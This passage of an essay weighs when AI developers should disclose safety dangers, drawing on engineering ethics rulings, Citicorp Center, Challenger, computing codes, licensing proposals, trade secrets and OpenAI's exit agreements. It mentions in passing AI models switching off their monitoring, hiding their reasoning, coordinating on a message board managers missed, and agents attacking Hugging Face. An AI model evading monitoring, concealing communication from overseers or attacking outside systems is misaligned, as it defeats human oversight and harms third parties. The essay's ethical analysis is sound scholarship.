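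In Case 13-9, an engineer investigated a structural collapse under a confidentiality agreement, and the parties to a lawsuit then agreed to seal his report permanently. He believed that his findings could prevent other collapses. In NSPE's *Confidentiality* (2014), the Board called this belief "prospective and speculative" and declined to follow Case 76-4. It advised him to ask his client to agree to a technical article that would not identify the case, and to go to the authorities only if the client refused and he was convinced that the threat was imminent or urgent.

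The Board relied on Case 07-3 for this result, but that case gives it little support. The engineer there had found the fault in public records, so he had no secret to keep, and the Board let him delay his report but not abandon it. In Case 13-9, a delay in reporting could become permanent.

In a similar later case, a fire killed and injured people, and a court-approved settlement barred an engineer from revealing her findings about the building materials. NSPE's Board told her to obey the settlement, partly because a court order has the force of law, and again suggested a general article. In another case, an engineer warned about flooding on a building site, but the owner dismissed him and built there anyway. The Board found that he had no duty to tell officials, since the main risk was to property and other professionals had taken over.

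However, a danger does not strictly have to be imminent for engineers to have a duty to report it. In Case 17-3, which NSPE summarises in a later ruling, an engineer examining a beam after an arson attack found that it had always been too weak for its load. He suspected that other houses of the same design had the same fault. The Board required him to notify the homeowners, their association and building officials, though nothing in the summary suggests that a collapse was near.

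### The rule behind the rulings

The Board decides such conflicts case by case, so any general rule has to be inferred from its rulings. The table gives one that fits most of them.

| What the engineer has found | Whom she must tell | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted money, but no danger | Nobody outside, though she may report it | 82-5 |
| A risk to property, or a lesson that might prevent later failures | Her client; she may also try to publish the lesson in general terms | 13-9, the flooded house |
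| A serious danger to life or health, with time to act | Her client, then officials if the client does not deal with it in a reasonable time | 76-4, 88-6, 89-7, 07-3 |
| A serious danger that people are living with unawares, especially an immediate one | Officials, and usually those people too | 90-5, 98-9, 17-3 |

Severity matters most, since only a danger to people creates a duty to report outside the organization. Certainty matters too, but the engineer does not need proof. Her professional judgement that harm is probable is enough, and a breach of an official standard can take the place of evidence of harm. In another ruling, NSPE's Board wrote of a "probable *or* imminent danger" (emphasis added), which suggests that a probable danger can create a duty even if it is not imminent. Imminence mainly determines how long the engineer may wait and how many people she must tell at once.

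None of these rulings requires an engineer to go to the press. She must tell people who can remove the danger or avoid it.

### What the rule means for the tester

The tester in the invented case found that a model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 200 runs. Her managers accept her result, so they have not overruled her about the fault, but they have decided to keep selling the model for eight weeks without telling anyone. Case 98-9 is the closest precedent because the building's owner also accepted the engineer's finding and planned a repair. A repair plan does not by itself entitle a company to keep people uninformed while they are still in danger.

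Whether they are in danger depends on what customers do with the model. If nobody's safety depends on the monitoring, the tester's position is like that of the engineer who complained about costs.

She also has to judge how likely harm is, which she cannot do from her test alone. Suppose customers give the model a million tasks a day, and the conditions of her test arise in one task in 10,000. At a failure rate of 3%, the model would switch off its monitoring three times a day, or about 170 times in the eight weeks before the repair. If the conditions arise in only one task in 100 million, the chance of even one failure in that period is about 1 in 60. She would need the company's usage records to know which estimate is closer.

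Under the engineers' rule, she should tell her managers in writing that customers who depend on the monitoring need to know about the fault, and ask them to check how often the conditions occur. If they refuse to warn those customers and she has good reason to think lives depend on the monitoring, she should tell a regulator. She can give the managers some time to act, but not the whole eight weeks, because by then the people at risk would no longer need a warning. The rule does not require her to tell the general public.

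### Risks that are uncertain, gradual or new

The engineer who found the weak roof could compare its 40 pounds per square foot with the required 80. AI developers have no agreed limit on how often a model may switch off its monitoring, so a tester cannot rely on the presumption of harm that helped Doe. Engineers also have long experience of roofs under snow, but nobody has comparable records for models that hide their reasoning.

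The Board requires less of engineers in its opinions on new technology than in its opinions on buildings. Case 96-4 concerned software for facilities such as nuclear plants and water systems. The software passed tests under existing standards but might fail under new ones still in draft. Further tests would delay its use by at least six months and cost the customer a lot of money. The Board told the engineer to recommend the tests on technical grounds alone and leave the business considerations to the company. NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* describes that case and applies similar reasoning to driverless cars in Case 16-5. An engineer on the risk team must state his concerns clearly and, if necessary, propose further study before the system goes into use. Neither opinion covers what the engineer should do if the company refuses.

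The rule also fits gradual risks badly. If each new model is slightly harder to control than the last, the danger may never seem imminent. An employee could honestly judge at every release that disaster was not close, including at a release that went on to cause one.

On one reading, the imminence threshold rightly screens out such worries. Many technical fears turn out to be mistaken, and an engineer who reports each one wastes officials' time and makes them less likely to listen to the next. Employers would also share less with employees if a speculative concern were enough to release employees from confidentiality. Waiting often produces better evidence, and when a danger is distant, a company can investigate before anyone raises an alarm. On this view, an AI developer who fears what the next model might do should argue her case inside the company and, if she can, publish research on the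 general problem.

The opposing reading is that the threshold fails when the possible harm is very great and nobody knows how likely it is. If an accident would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is 100 lives at a probability of one in a hundred, but only 0.01 lives at one in a million. An engineer who cannot tell which probability is right has a strong reason to let an independent expert examine the evidence. Waiting until the danger is imminent could leave too little time to prevent it. In Case 13-9, sealing the report also made it harder to find out whether the engineer's fear was justified.

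Defenders of the threshold can reply that anyone could justify a disclosure this way by imagining a large enough disaster. That objection is strong when the disclosure is based on pure speculation, but much weaker when it is based on a test result that an outsider could repeat.

A confidential report to a regulator should also require less certainty than a public announcement, because it does far less harm if it is mistaken. For severe AI risks, checkable evidence of a serious fault should therefore be enough for a confidential report once managers have refused to deal with the fault, even if nobody can say when or whether it will cause harm. If harm is not imminent, developers would still have good reason to try internal channels first and not to go to the press.

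### Citicorp Center

William LeMessurier designed the steel frame of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan completed in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so he stood the tower on four columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how a student's phone call in 1978 led LeMessurier to reconsider winds that strike the building diagonally. *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* (Holland) names two students who may have prompted him, Diane Hartley and Lee DeCarolis.

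LeMessurier found that diagonal winds increased the strain in some of the tower's braces by 40%. The effect on the joints was much greater, because the building's weight offsets part of the wind's pull but does not increase with the wind. If the wind pulls on a joint with a force of 100 and the weight offsets 75, the bolts must hold 25. If the pull rises to 140, they must hold 65, which is 160% more. The steel contractor had also used bolts instead of the stronger welds in the original design, and LeMessurier's colleagues had approved too few bolts.

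He calculated that each year there was a one-in-16 chance of a storm strong enough to destroy the tower. A 410-ton concrete block at the top, which slid to counteract swaying, reduced the chance to one in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

LeMessurier risked lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace by reporting the flaw. His insurer warned him not to discuss it with anyone else, but within days he told the architect and then the bank. On 8 August 1978 he explained everything to city officials. The bank brought in welders to reinforce more than 200 joints at night, while the Red Cross and the city planned an evacuation of the surrounding district. On 1 September Hurricane Ella seemed to be heading for New York, but it turned out to sea, and the welders finished in October.

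Citicorp's press release, however, reported the engineers' assurances that "there is no danger". The bank attributed the work to caution and cited new wind data, a partly true explanation that LeMessurier had supplied. A newspaper strike began just before he was due to speak to the *New York Times*. Kremer reports in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* that LeMessurier himself told a trade magazine that the tower had well over the support it needed. He later defended such statements as "white lies" that spared people terror. The public learned of the full danger only in 1995.

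Ethics textbooks presented LeMessurier as a model. Kremer thinks this praise leaves out the people who worked and lived nearby, and notes that the case helped prompt the Board's ruling in Case 98-9. LeMessurier deserves credit for telling the people who could repair the building, but he then helped mislead those who might have chosen to avoid it. The bank and the city officials who repeated the story share the blame.

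Telling the public would probably not have sped up the repair, since the bank was paying for it and the city already knew, but it would have let people decide whether to stay. A yearly risk of one in 16, spread evenly, comes to about 1% over two months. The true figure would have been higher in hurricane season and lower as the welders strengthened the joints. Some office workers would have accepted that risk, and others would reasonably have stayed at home. An announcement might have caused panic, but calm wording and clear instructions for storms would have reduced that danger, as the Board suggested.

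Other engineers lost more from the secrecy. Engineers Ireland points out that LeMessurier did not try at the time to get New York's building code changed. He also never released his internal report or the wind-tunnel tests, so nobody could check his conclusions independently. Kremer adds that LeMessurier told an MIT audience he knew of another fifty-storey building likely to collapse, and refused to name it.

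Independent checking might have shown that the alarm was exaggerated. Park, Duthinh and colleagues analysed a similar building and suggested that the history of the design and its repair may need to be re-examined. Duthinh (2020) then concluded in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* that the combinations of wind loads that caused such concern in 1978 are too rare for designers to need to consider.

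This is some evidence for the worry about false alarms, but not for the imminence threshold in particular. LeMessurier had a calculation and wind-tunnel data, and hurricane season was under way, so he would have met almost any reasonable threshold. He was right to report what he believed at the time, and letting more experts see the data was the best way to find out if he was wrong.

### The Challenger launch

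Before the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, objected that the boosters could be dangerous. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, about the joints on 31 July 1985. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch the next morning, he and his colleagues persuaded Lund to recommend a delay.

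NASA managers challenged the recommendation in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer among themselves and reversed the recommendation. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly calls this an unethical way to decide. According to the Online Ethics Center, which publishes teaching cases, the managers feared that NASA would stop using Thiokol as its only supplier of boosters. NASA had also put the burden of proof on those who thought the flight was unsafe, and Boisjoly lacked conclusive data. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

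The engineers had raised their concerns with both their employer and its client, but the client's most senior officials did not know. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision were unaware of the engineers' continuing opposition and of the recent problems with the O-rings. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Another Online Ethics Center page recounts that Al McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, learned at the launch that a NASA manager on the call had not passed the concerns on to other NASA officials.

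On the last night, a call to those officials would probably have done more good than a call to a newspaper. Case 88-6, decided two years later, supports such a step, since the Board expected the city engineer to look beyond the superiors who had ignored her. The engineers may have assumed, as is natural in a large organisation, that NASA's managers would report the dispute upwards. The astronauts had the most at stake and, if told, could also have asked for a delay or refused to fly.

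In the six months after Boisjoly's memo, an independent expert could have tested the seals in the cold and perhaps supplied the evidence he lacked on the night before the launch. But if he had gone outside the company then, Thiokol could have called his fear speculative, since earlier shuttles had returned safely. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had known about problems with the joint for years and had come to treat them as "an acceptable flight risk". NASA had also minimised the problems in briefings to management. A strict imminence rule would have allowed Boisjoly to speak outside the company only once a cold launch was about to happen, leaving almost no time to check whether he was right.

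Philosophers such as Richard De George would also ask for documented evidence before saying that an engineer must go public, and Boisjoly could not fully supply it. But asking for a delay requires less evidence than accusing a company of recklessness. Waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so a substantial chance of failure was reason enough to postpone the launch.

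AI companies can have similar gaps between the people who know about a danger and those who make the decisions, as OpenAI did with its agents' message board. If managers overrule an AI developer, she should therefore check whether the people who will approve the release have seen her results, and send them the results herself if they have not.

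## Whether AI developers are bound by a professional code

The engineers' code specifies when to take a concern past one's managers, but most AI developers do not belong to the profession that wrote it. A code can bind someone who promised to follow it or whose work legally requires it. It can also describe a duty she would have anyway. How far any code binds AI developers depends partly on how closely their work resembles an established profession.

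### What gives a professional code its force

Codes in medicine and engineering get much of their force from five features of the work. Practitioners have specialised knowledge, so the people who depend on them cannot easily judge their work. They need a licence, and a disciplinary body can take it away. They share a public purpose, such as health or safe buildings, which helps them decide what comes first when duties conflict. They also have some independence from whoever pays them, because if they refuse a bad order, the employer must turn to others bound by the same code.

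AI developers have specialised knowledge, since a customer cannot judge a model's safeguards from tests she has never seen. Their training is less uniform than a doctor's. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, found that leading universities' AI programmes had many courses in common, but very few required courses in safety, security or ethics.

Nobody needs a licence to build or test an AI model. Sharma points out that American courts have refused to hold programmers to a professional standard of care, partly because programmers aren't licensed. In a 1992 dispute over a hospital's computer system, a federal court reasoned that clients trust professionals because of licensing and higher standards, and have no grounds for that trust in people who aren't bound by a higher code.

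A shared purpose is harder to find among AI developers than among doctors, who disagree about treatments but agree that they are trying to make the patient well. Developers at the same company can disagree about whether its next model should exist. In November 2026, some of those who feared their employers' unreleased models thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

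AI developers also have little independence from their employers. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a developer who loses her job at one has few other places to do the same work. If she loses it for refusing a task, no professional rule requires her replacement to refuse that task too.

AI developers' lack of a licence matters less than it might seem. Many American engineers in industry also work without one, because state laws commonly exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. An unlicensed engineer who discovers that a car's brakes fail still has to tell someone. Licensed engineers can be penalised for staying silent, and those who must approve building plans can withhold approval, but AI developers face no such penalty and have no such power.

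### The computing codes

Two codes come closest to covering AI developers. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing specialists, addresses its current code (ACM, 2018) to everyone who works in computing. IEEE, a large engineering society, last revised its code for members in June 2020.

| Subject | ACM code | IEEE code |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Avoid harm, and undo or reduce unintended harm as far as possible | Put the safety, health and welfare of the public first |
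| Reporting risks | Report signs that a system could cause harm; whistleblowing may be necessary if those in charge do nothing about them | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" |
| Honesty | Tell the appropriate parties about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems | Be honest and realistic in claims and estimates |
| Confidentiality | Keep secrets unless they are evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code; then tell only appropriate authorities | Protect people's privacy; no clause on employers' secrets |

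ACM's code also has a rule for machine learning, the technique behind modern AI models. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible must reassess its risks frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. They must also report to the appropriate parties anything that might result in major risk.

The exception to confidentiality depends on whether someone has broken a rule. Hiding a bad test result from people who rely on the safeguard might break one, since the code requires full disclosure to the appropriate parties. The bad result alone does not show a breach, because even careful companies build models that fail tests. In the invented case, the tester could argue that her managers breached the code by not telling customers about the monitoring fault. If she is right, the code would allow her to tell a regulator but not a newspaper. She would have to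 assess the danger carefully first, because the code warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

As written, the IEEE code's duty to disclose is broader, since it doesn't specify a recipient or make an exception for an employer's secrets. But the code doesn't explain how an engineer should reconcile that duty with a confidentiality agreement.

Under ACM's code, it is also unacceptable for managers to design a process that tends to enable violations of the code. That would include a secrecy policy that left staff no way to report a danger.

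These duties have little enforcement behind them. Communications of the ACM notes that members agree to abide by the code, so a member has made a promise that other developers have not. If she has also signed a confidentiality agreement, the two promises may conflict, and her employer never agreed that ACM's code should prevail.

ACM applies its enforcement procedures only to members. The heaviest penalty is expulsion, and lighter ones include a letter of admonishment and a ban on attending conferences. After a full hearing, three-quarters of the governing council must vote for any penalty. According to IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021), people can file complaints against members, staff and outsiders who take part in IEEE activities. IEEE's bylaws (2022) provide for expulsion, suspension and censure.

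Neither professional society can stop anyone from working as an AI developer. The most either can do to a member who hides a danger is expel her, but her employer may fire her if she reveals it without permission.

A professional society also can't do much for a member who speaks up. Salvador Castro, an engineer at the medical device maker Air-Shields, found a serious flaw in an infant incubator that the company could have fixed cheaply. When he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, Air-Shields fired him. According to *Engineering Ethics*, an IEEE society gave him an award in 2001 and promised to file a supporting brief in his lawsuit, but by then he had already lost his job.

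### Whether reading a code changes decisions

A code without penalties could still influence people by reminding them what they ought to do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was ACM's code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

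Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas about user data, code quality, the responsibility to report a problem and similar subjects. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pass pollution tests although they emitted far more on the road. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the professional code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. In the real case, engineers raised objections with managers but did not go to the authorities.

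The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On the vignette about reporting, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who did not. In groups this small, this gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. The comparison group also received a general message about ethics, so the experiment measured only what ACM's text added to that message. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

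This is an early finding from one questionnaire, and previous experiments in other fields had mixed results. It is a reason to doubt that much would come from an oath alone, such as the "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers in TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. It is weak evidence about a code that a licensing board enforces, because nobody in the experiment could lose anything by ignoring the text.

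Students may learn more from real cases than from principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. But students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

### Why medical principles may not transfer to AI

Brent Mittelstadt had a broader explanation of why codes might fail in AI. By the time he published *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), at least 84 initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI. These had largely converged on something like the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

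1. Broad principles do not settle hard cases by themselves.
2. They guide doctors because medicine has common aims and duties to patients, a long history of professional norms, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.
3. AI development lacks these supports.
4. Therefore agreement on similar principles will not be enough to make AI development ethical.

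A doctor deciding whether to reveal a danger can look up a threshold in her profession's guidance and ask an ethics committee, and she knows she may have to justify her decision. An AI developer can't learn from the principle "avoid harm" how likely a harm must be to warrant disclosure, or whom to tell.

The claim that AI lacks accountability is less true of companies than it was in 2019, because California and the EU now require some of them to report serious incidents. But those rules do not make individual developers answerable to a professional body. A field can also protect outsiders without owing each of them what a doctor owes a patient. Engineering's code, for example, ranks public safety above the client's wishes.

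Mittelstadt's argument is also weaker against specific rules. A rule such as "tell a regulator about a serious fault if your managers will not act" leaves much less to interpretation than "avoid harm". He suggested licensing people who develop high-risk systems, and he did not conclude that professional ethics was useless for AI.

### Sharma's proposal for a licence

Schneier notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to give AI engineering the professional features it lacks. Engineers would need standardised training and a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board that included members of the public would define the profession, and the board and professional associations would set technical and ethical standards. Engineers who broke them could lose their licences,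 and people harmed by bad work could sue for malpractice.

Sharma argues that engineers could then refuse orders that conflicted with these standards, much as a doctor can refuse to see more patients than she can treat safely. They could also cite the standards to justify sharing safety information with engineers elsewhere. In aviation, professional associations encourage airlines and manufacturers to share reports of safety problems. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge from colleagues for personal gain. Sharma would similarly require AI companies to share information about serious risks, even if they considered it a trade secret.

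The tester might not benefit from this, because Sharma would exempt research that does not produce systems for public use and would let the board decide whether testing models counts as AI engineering. A narrow definition could leave out the people who first learn about a danger. For example, a scheme that covered only commercial products might not have applied to the staff who ran the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

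Malpractice law could even protect developers who stay silent about faults. Sharma wants courts to judge engineers by the customary practice of their profession, so that juries do not punish reasonable experts for honest mistakes. If AI developers customarily told nobody outside the company about faults, a developer who stayed silent would meet that standard. The profession would need an explicit rule on reporting to prevent this.

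Sharma restated the proposal on 7 October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, in an interview for Gosier's *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (2026). She said a profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign", because they could show that the order conflicted with professional standards. She also said developing a profession was "not a quick fix" like passing a licensing law. In her account, professions develop when the engineers who build the products can meet freely, share information and improve their skills.

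An engineer who refuses to approve a model has little power if managers can ask a colleague to approve it instead. Her refusal could stop the release if the company needed a licensed engineer's approval and anyone who approved a dangerous model risked losing their licence. Castro's dismissal shows that a professional code does not guarantee anyone's job, so dissenters would also need protection in employment law. They would need permission to disclose a model's faults as well, because refusing to approve it does not inform anyone outside the company.

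### Objections to licensing

Professional standards may develop too slowly for AI. Sharma's model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took six years to prepare, while AI companies release new models within months. The law professor Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is new and its experts have not agreed on standards. Sharma replies that this is why the field should organise itself. Technical rules might well be out of date by the time they appeared, but a duty to report serious faults would apply however engineers trained the next model.

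Licensing can also keep capable people out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences mainly protect existing practitioners, but argues that they make sense where customers cannot judge the quality of the work. She adds that a portable licence could help engineers leave a large company by proving their competence to investors. For risk information, the greater worry is that a board might require a licence for testing AI, which could stop outside researchers, like those who discovered the wiki edits, from finding such problems.

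A few companies employ many of the leading experts, so those companies could dominate the board. Sharma acknowledges that practising doctors control many medical boards, which often enforce standards weakly because they lack money and staff. She proposes proper funding, more members from outside the profession, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These measures would help, but the board would still rely on industry experts to judge what is dangerous, who might treat their employers' secrecy as normal.

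In large teams, it is difficult to decide who is responsible. Sharma addresses this problem using the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change because he assumed the colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistakes. The American Society of Civil Engineers ruled that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from its training data to its safety tests. That would give the approver a strong reason to ask about bad results, though she could still miss one that nobody told her about.

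AI models now write much of the code at leading companies, and a licensing board cannot discipline a model. The board could hold the engineer who approves the code responsible, as it would if she had used software for her calculations. But her approval means little if she receives more code than she can read. Automation also makes it easier for a company to do without engineers who refuse an order, which weakens the power to dissent that Sharma hopes to create.

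### Duties without a profession

An AI developer who belongs to no profession still has the duties of ordinary morality. If she knows about a serious danger that others cannot discover, she should tell someone who can act, at least when this requires little sacrifice. Telling her manager usually requires little, but she could lose her job for telling a regulator against orders, so knowing about the danger is, by itself, a weaker reason to tell a regulator.

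A developer who helped create a danger should be willing to sacrifice more to warn people about it. An engineer who removed a safeguard has a stronger duty to warn people about the consequences than a colleague who read about them in an internal message. On a team of several hundred, each person may bear little of the blame, but one person can give the warning. The tester did not cause the monitoring fault. But if customers trust the model partly because the company tests it, her work contributes to that trust, and she has some responsibility to see that it is not misplaced.

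A person's duty also depends on her ability to prevent harm. An executive who can delay a release has a heavier duty than a tester who can only report what she found, and nobody has much reason to risk her job for a warning that would change nothing. People can misjudge their ability to prevent harm when each assumes that someone else will act, as the engineer in Kansas City did.

These duties also apply to people a licensing scheme might miss, including managers without technical training and former staff. But ordinary morality has no agreed threshold for reporting, and the tester has no professional board to ask whether 6 failures in 200 runs are enough to report.

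## Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and the law

Nearly all AI developers have signed a contract with their employer, and it usually includes a confidentiality agreement covering information the company has not published. Some contracts add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when it reveals no secret. Trade secret law separately protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. There are moral reasons for each of these restrictions, but those reasons may not apply to information about danger.

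### The case for commercial secrecy

The most familiar argument for trade secrets is about incentives:

1. New technology often costs much more to develop than to copy.
2. If rivals could copy it freely, they could undercut the company that paid for the research.
3. Companies that expected this would do less research.
4. The public benefits from the research.
5. Therefore companies should be able to keep such information from their rivals.

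The philosopher Edwin Hettinger doubted this argument in "Justifying Intellectual Property" (1989). Patents require inventors to publish their inventions, so others can learn from them, but a trade secret may stay hidden forever. Lynn Sharp Paine replied in 1991 that the case for protecting trade secrets rests less on incentives than on people's freedom to decide whom they tell about their ideas, on relationships of trust, and on fair competition. Her view helps explain why a company that bribes a rival's engineer for a design acts wrongly even if the bribe has no effect on future research.

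The objection to free riding is about fairness. A company that copies a training method gains at the expense of the company that paid to discover it, which seems unfair even if the discoverer would have done the research anyway. Employees have also promised to keep their employer's secrets, usually for a good salary, and the employer gave them access because of that promise.

Confidentiality also lets colleagues speak openly, and a company that fears leaks may show its test results to fewer staff. More secrecy between teams would make managers more likely to miss warnings, as happened with the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

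These reasons are much better at justifying secrecy about a model's design than about its dangers.

| Reason for secrecy | A model's design | Test results | Incidents | Criticism of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding investment | Strong | Some force if the result reveals a method | Weak | None |
| Preventing free riding | Strong | Weak for safety findings | Weak | None |
| Keeping a promise | Strong if she made it freely | Strong unless silence leaves people in danger | Strong unless silence leaves people in danger | Applies only if she agreed not to criticise |
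| Letting colleagues speak openly | Some force | Protects who said what, not the result | Protects the names of staff, not the event | Protects private remarks by others |

A model's design includes its code, training methods and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Publishing these would immediately help competitors but rarely help customers protect themselves. A regulator might still need to know about a dangerous design choice, such as a training method that rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning.

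Test results are harder to classify as trade secrets. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a company's safety process could be a trade secret if it gives the company an advantage, but that a finding of substantial risk may not be one. A company could object that American trade secret law can also protect negative results, because a rival that learns which methods fail does not have to try them.

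A rival that learns how one company's safeguard fails can repair its own and protect its customers. If five companies each found ten faults the others had missed and shared them all, each would learn of 40 more without paying to find them. A company that shared its results while the others kept quiet would be at a disadvantage, which is a reason to require all of them to share.

American pesticide law already lets the public see manufacturers' data on how a registered pesticide affects health and the environment, but protects their manufacturing processes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court largely upheld this arrangement for companies that knew the rule when they submitted their data.

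Trade secrecy is meant to protect a company's advantage over competitors who lack its information. A company that hides an incident can also profit, but mostly because its customers do not know about it. A car maker that conceals faulty brakes profits from secrecy too, but that does not entitle it to the profit. An incident report may contain real secrets, such as the layout of the company's network, but the company can remove these and still describe what happened.

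People can criticize a company without revealing its secrets. The best argument for a non-disparagement clause is that people tend to believe insiders, and a company may be unable to answer unfair criticism without revealing confidential facts. A mutual clause can also help settle a lawsuit. But defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, and a large AI company can reach the public far more easily than a researcher who has left it. A clause that forbids true and fair criticism of safety gives the company more protection than the risk of unfair criticism justifies.

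### When a promise of silence lacks moral force

A promise to do something seriously wrong does not bind the person who made it. But keeping quiet is often harmless, so an employee who knows of a danger is usually released from her confidentiality agreement only as far as someone needs the information. Apotex's contract with Nancy Olivieri could fairly have stopped her from giving the company's production methods to a rival, but not from warning the patients in her clinical trial.

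A danger may cancel an employee's promise of confidentiality or only outweigh it. If it only outweighs the promise, she should still keep as much of the promise as she can, for example by leaving out technical details that a regulator does not need. Most confidentiality agreements are better described this way, since they serve an honest purpose but are too broad. She has little obligation to keep even part of an agreement that a company drafted to hide a danger it already knew about.

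A promise can also fail because of its effect on people who were never party to it:

1. An agreement between two people cannot cancel what either of them owes to a third.
2. Some employees owe a warning to people their company's systems endanger.
3. Those people did not agree to the employee's silence.
4. Therefore the employee's confidentiality agreement does not cancel that duty.

An employer will probably dispute the second premise, because most of the public's claims are against the company. The argument does work for someone who helped create the danger, such as an engineer who removed a safeguard. The contract can affect what even the engineer should do, because she could be sued for giving a warning, but that risk does not show that she never had a duty to warn.

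Pressure also undermines a promise. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with what would otherwise have happened. If an employer offers a departing researcher extra money for her silence, she can refuse and be no worse off. If it threatens to take back pay she has already earned, she loses that pay by refusing. A promise made under that threat is more like one made to a robber than an ordinary bargain.

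Hard bargaining isn't always coercion. An applicant who dislikes a confidentiality clause can turn the job down, and many people accept such clauses without regret. The choice is less free if every company building the most capable models demands the same terms, because refusing would mean giving up that kind of work, but even then nobody has taken anything from the applicant.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

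OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a financial stake in the company that "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it. People who left OpenAI from 2017 onwards commonly risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

The agreement barred people who signed it from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives or revealing that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* adds that they took on unlimited personal liability for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. Some had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo.

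Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. He announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. On 11 May he confirmed in an online comment that he had not signed the agreement, and put the equity he had given up at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He had no particular accusation in mind, but wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future".

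On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him on the clause: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then obtained company documents. Gizmodo reports that Altman's signature apparently appeared on some of the provisions for taking back equity, and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap's on the non-disclosure agreement.

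Altman was responsible for knowing what he signed, although his signature does not prove that he read it. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it cannot settle the matter alone.

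OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. The company said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed most of them.

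Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity does not answer the moral objection. Those who signed because of the threat gave the company no reason to carry it out. On Nozick's distinction, their promises had little moral force from the start, because the company was demanding their silence in exchange for letting them keep equity they already owned.

It is hard to tell how completely OpenAI kept its word. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that the company released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. The others' silence proves little, because anyone still under the agreement might not be free to mention it. The exception for mutual clauses could also matter, since senior staff often know more and are better placed to negotiate such terms.

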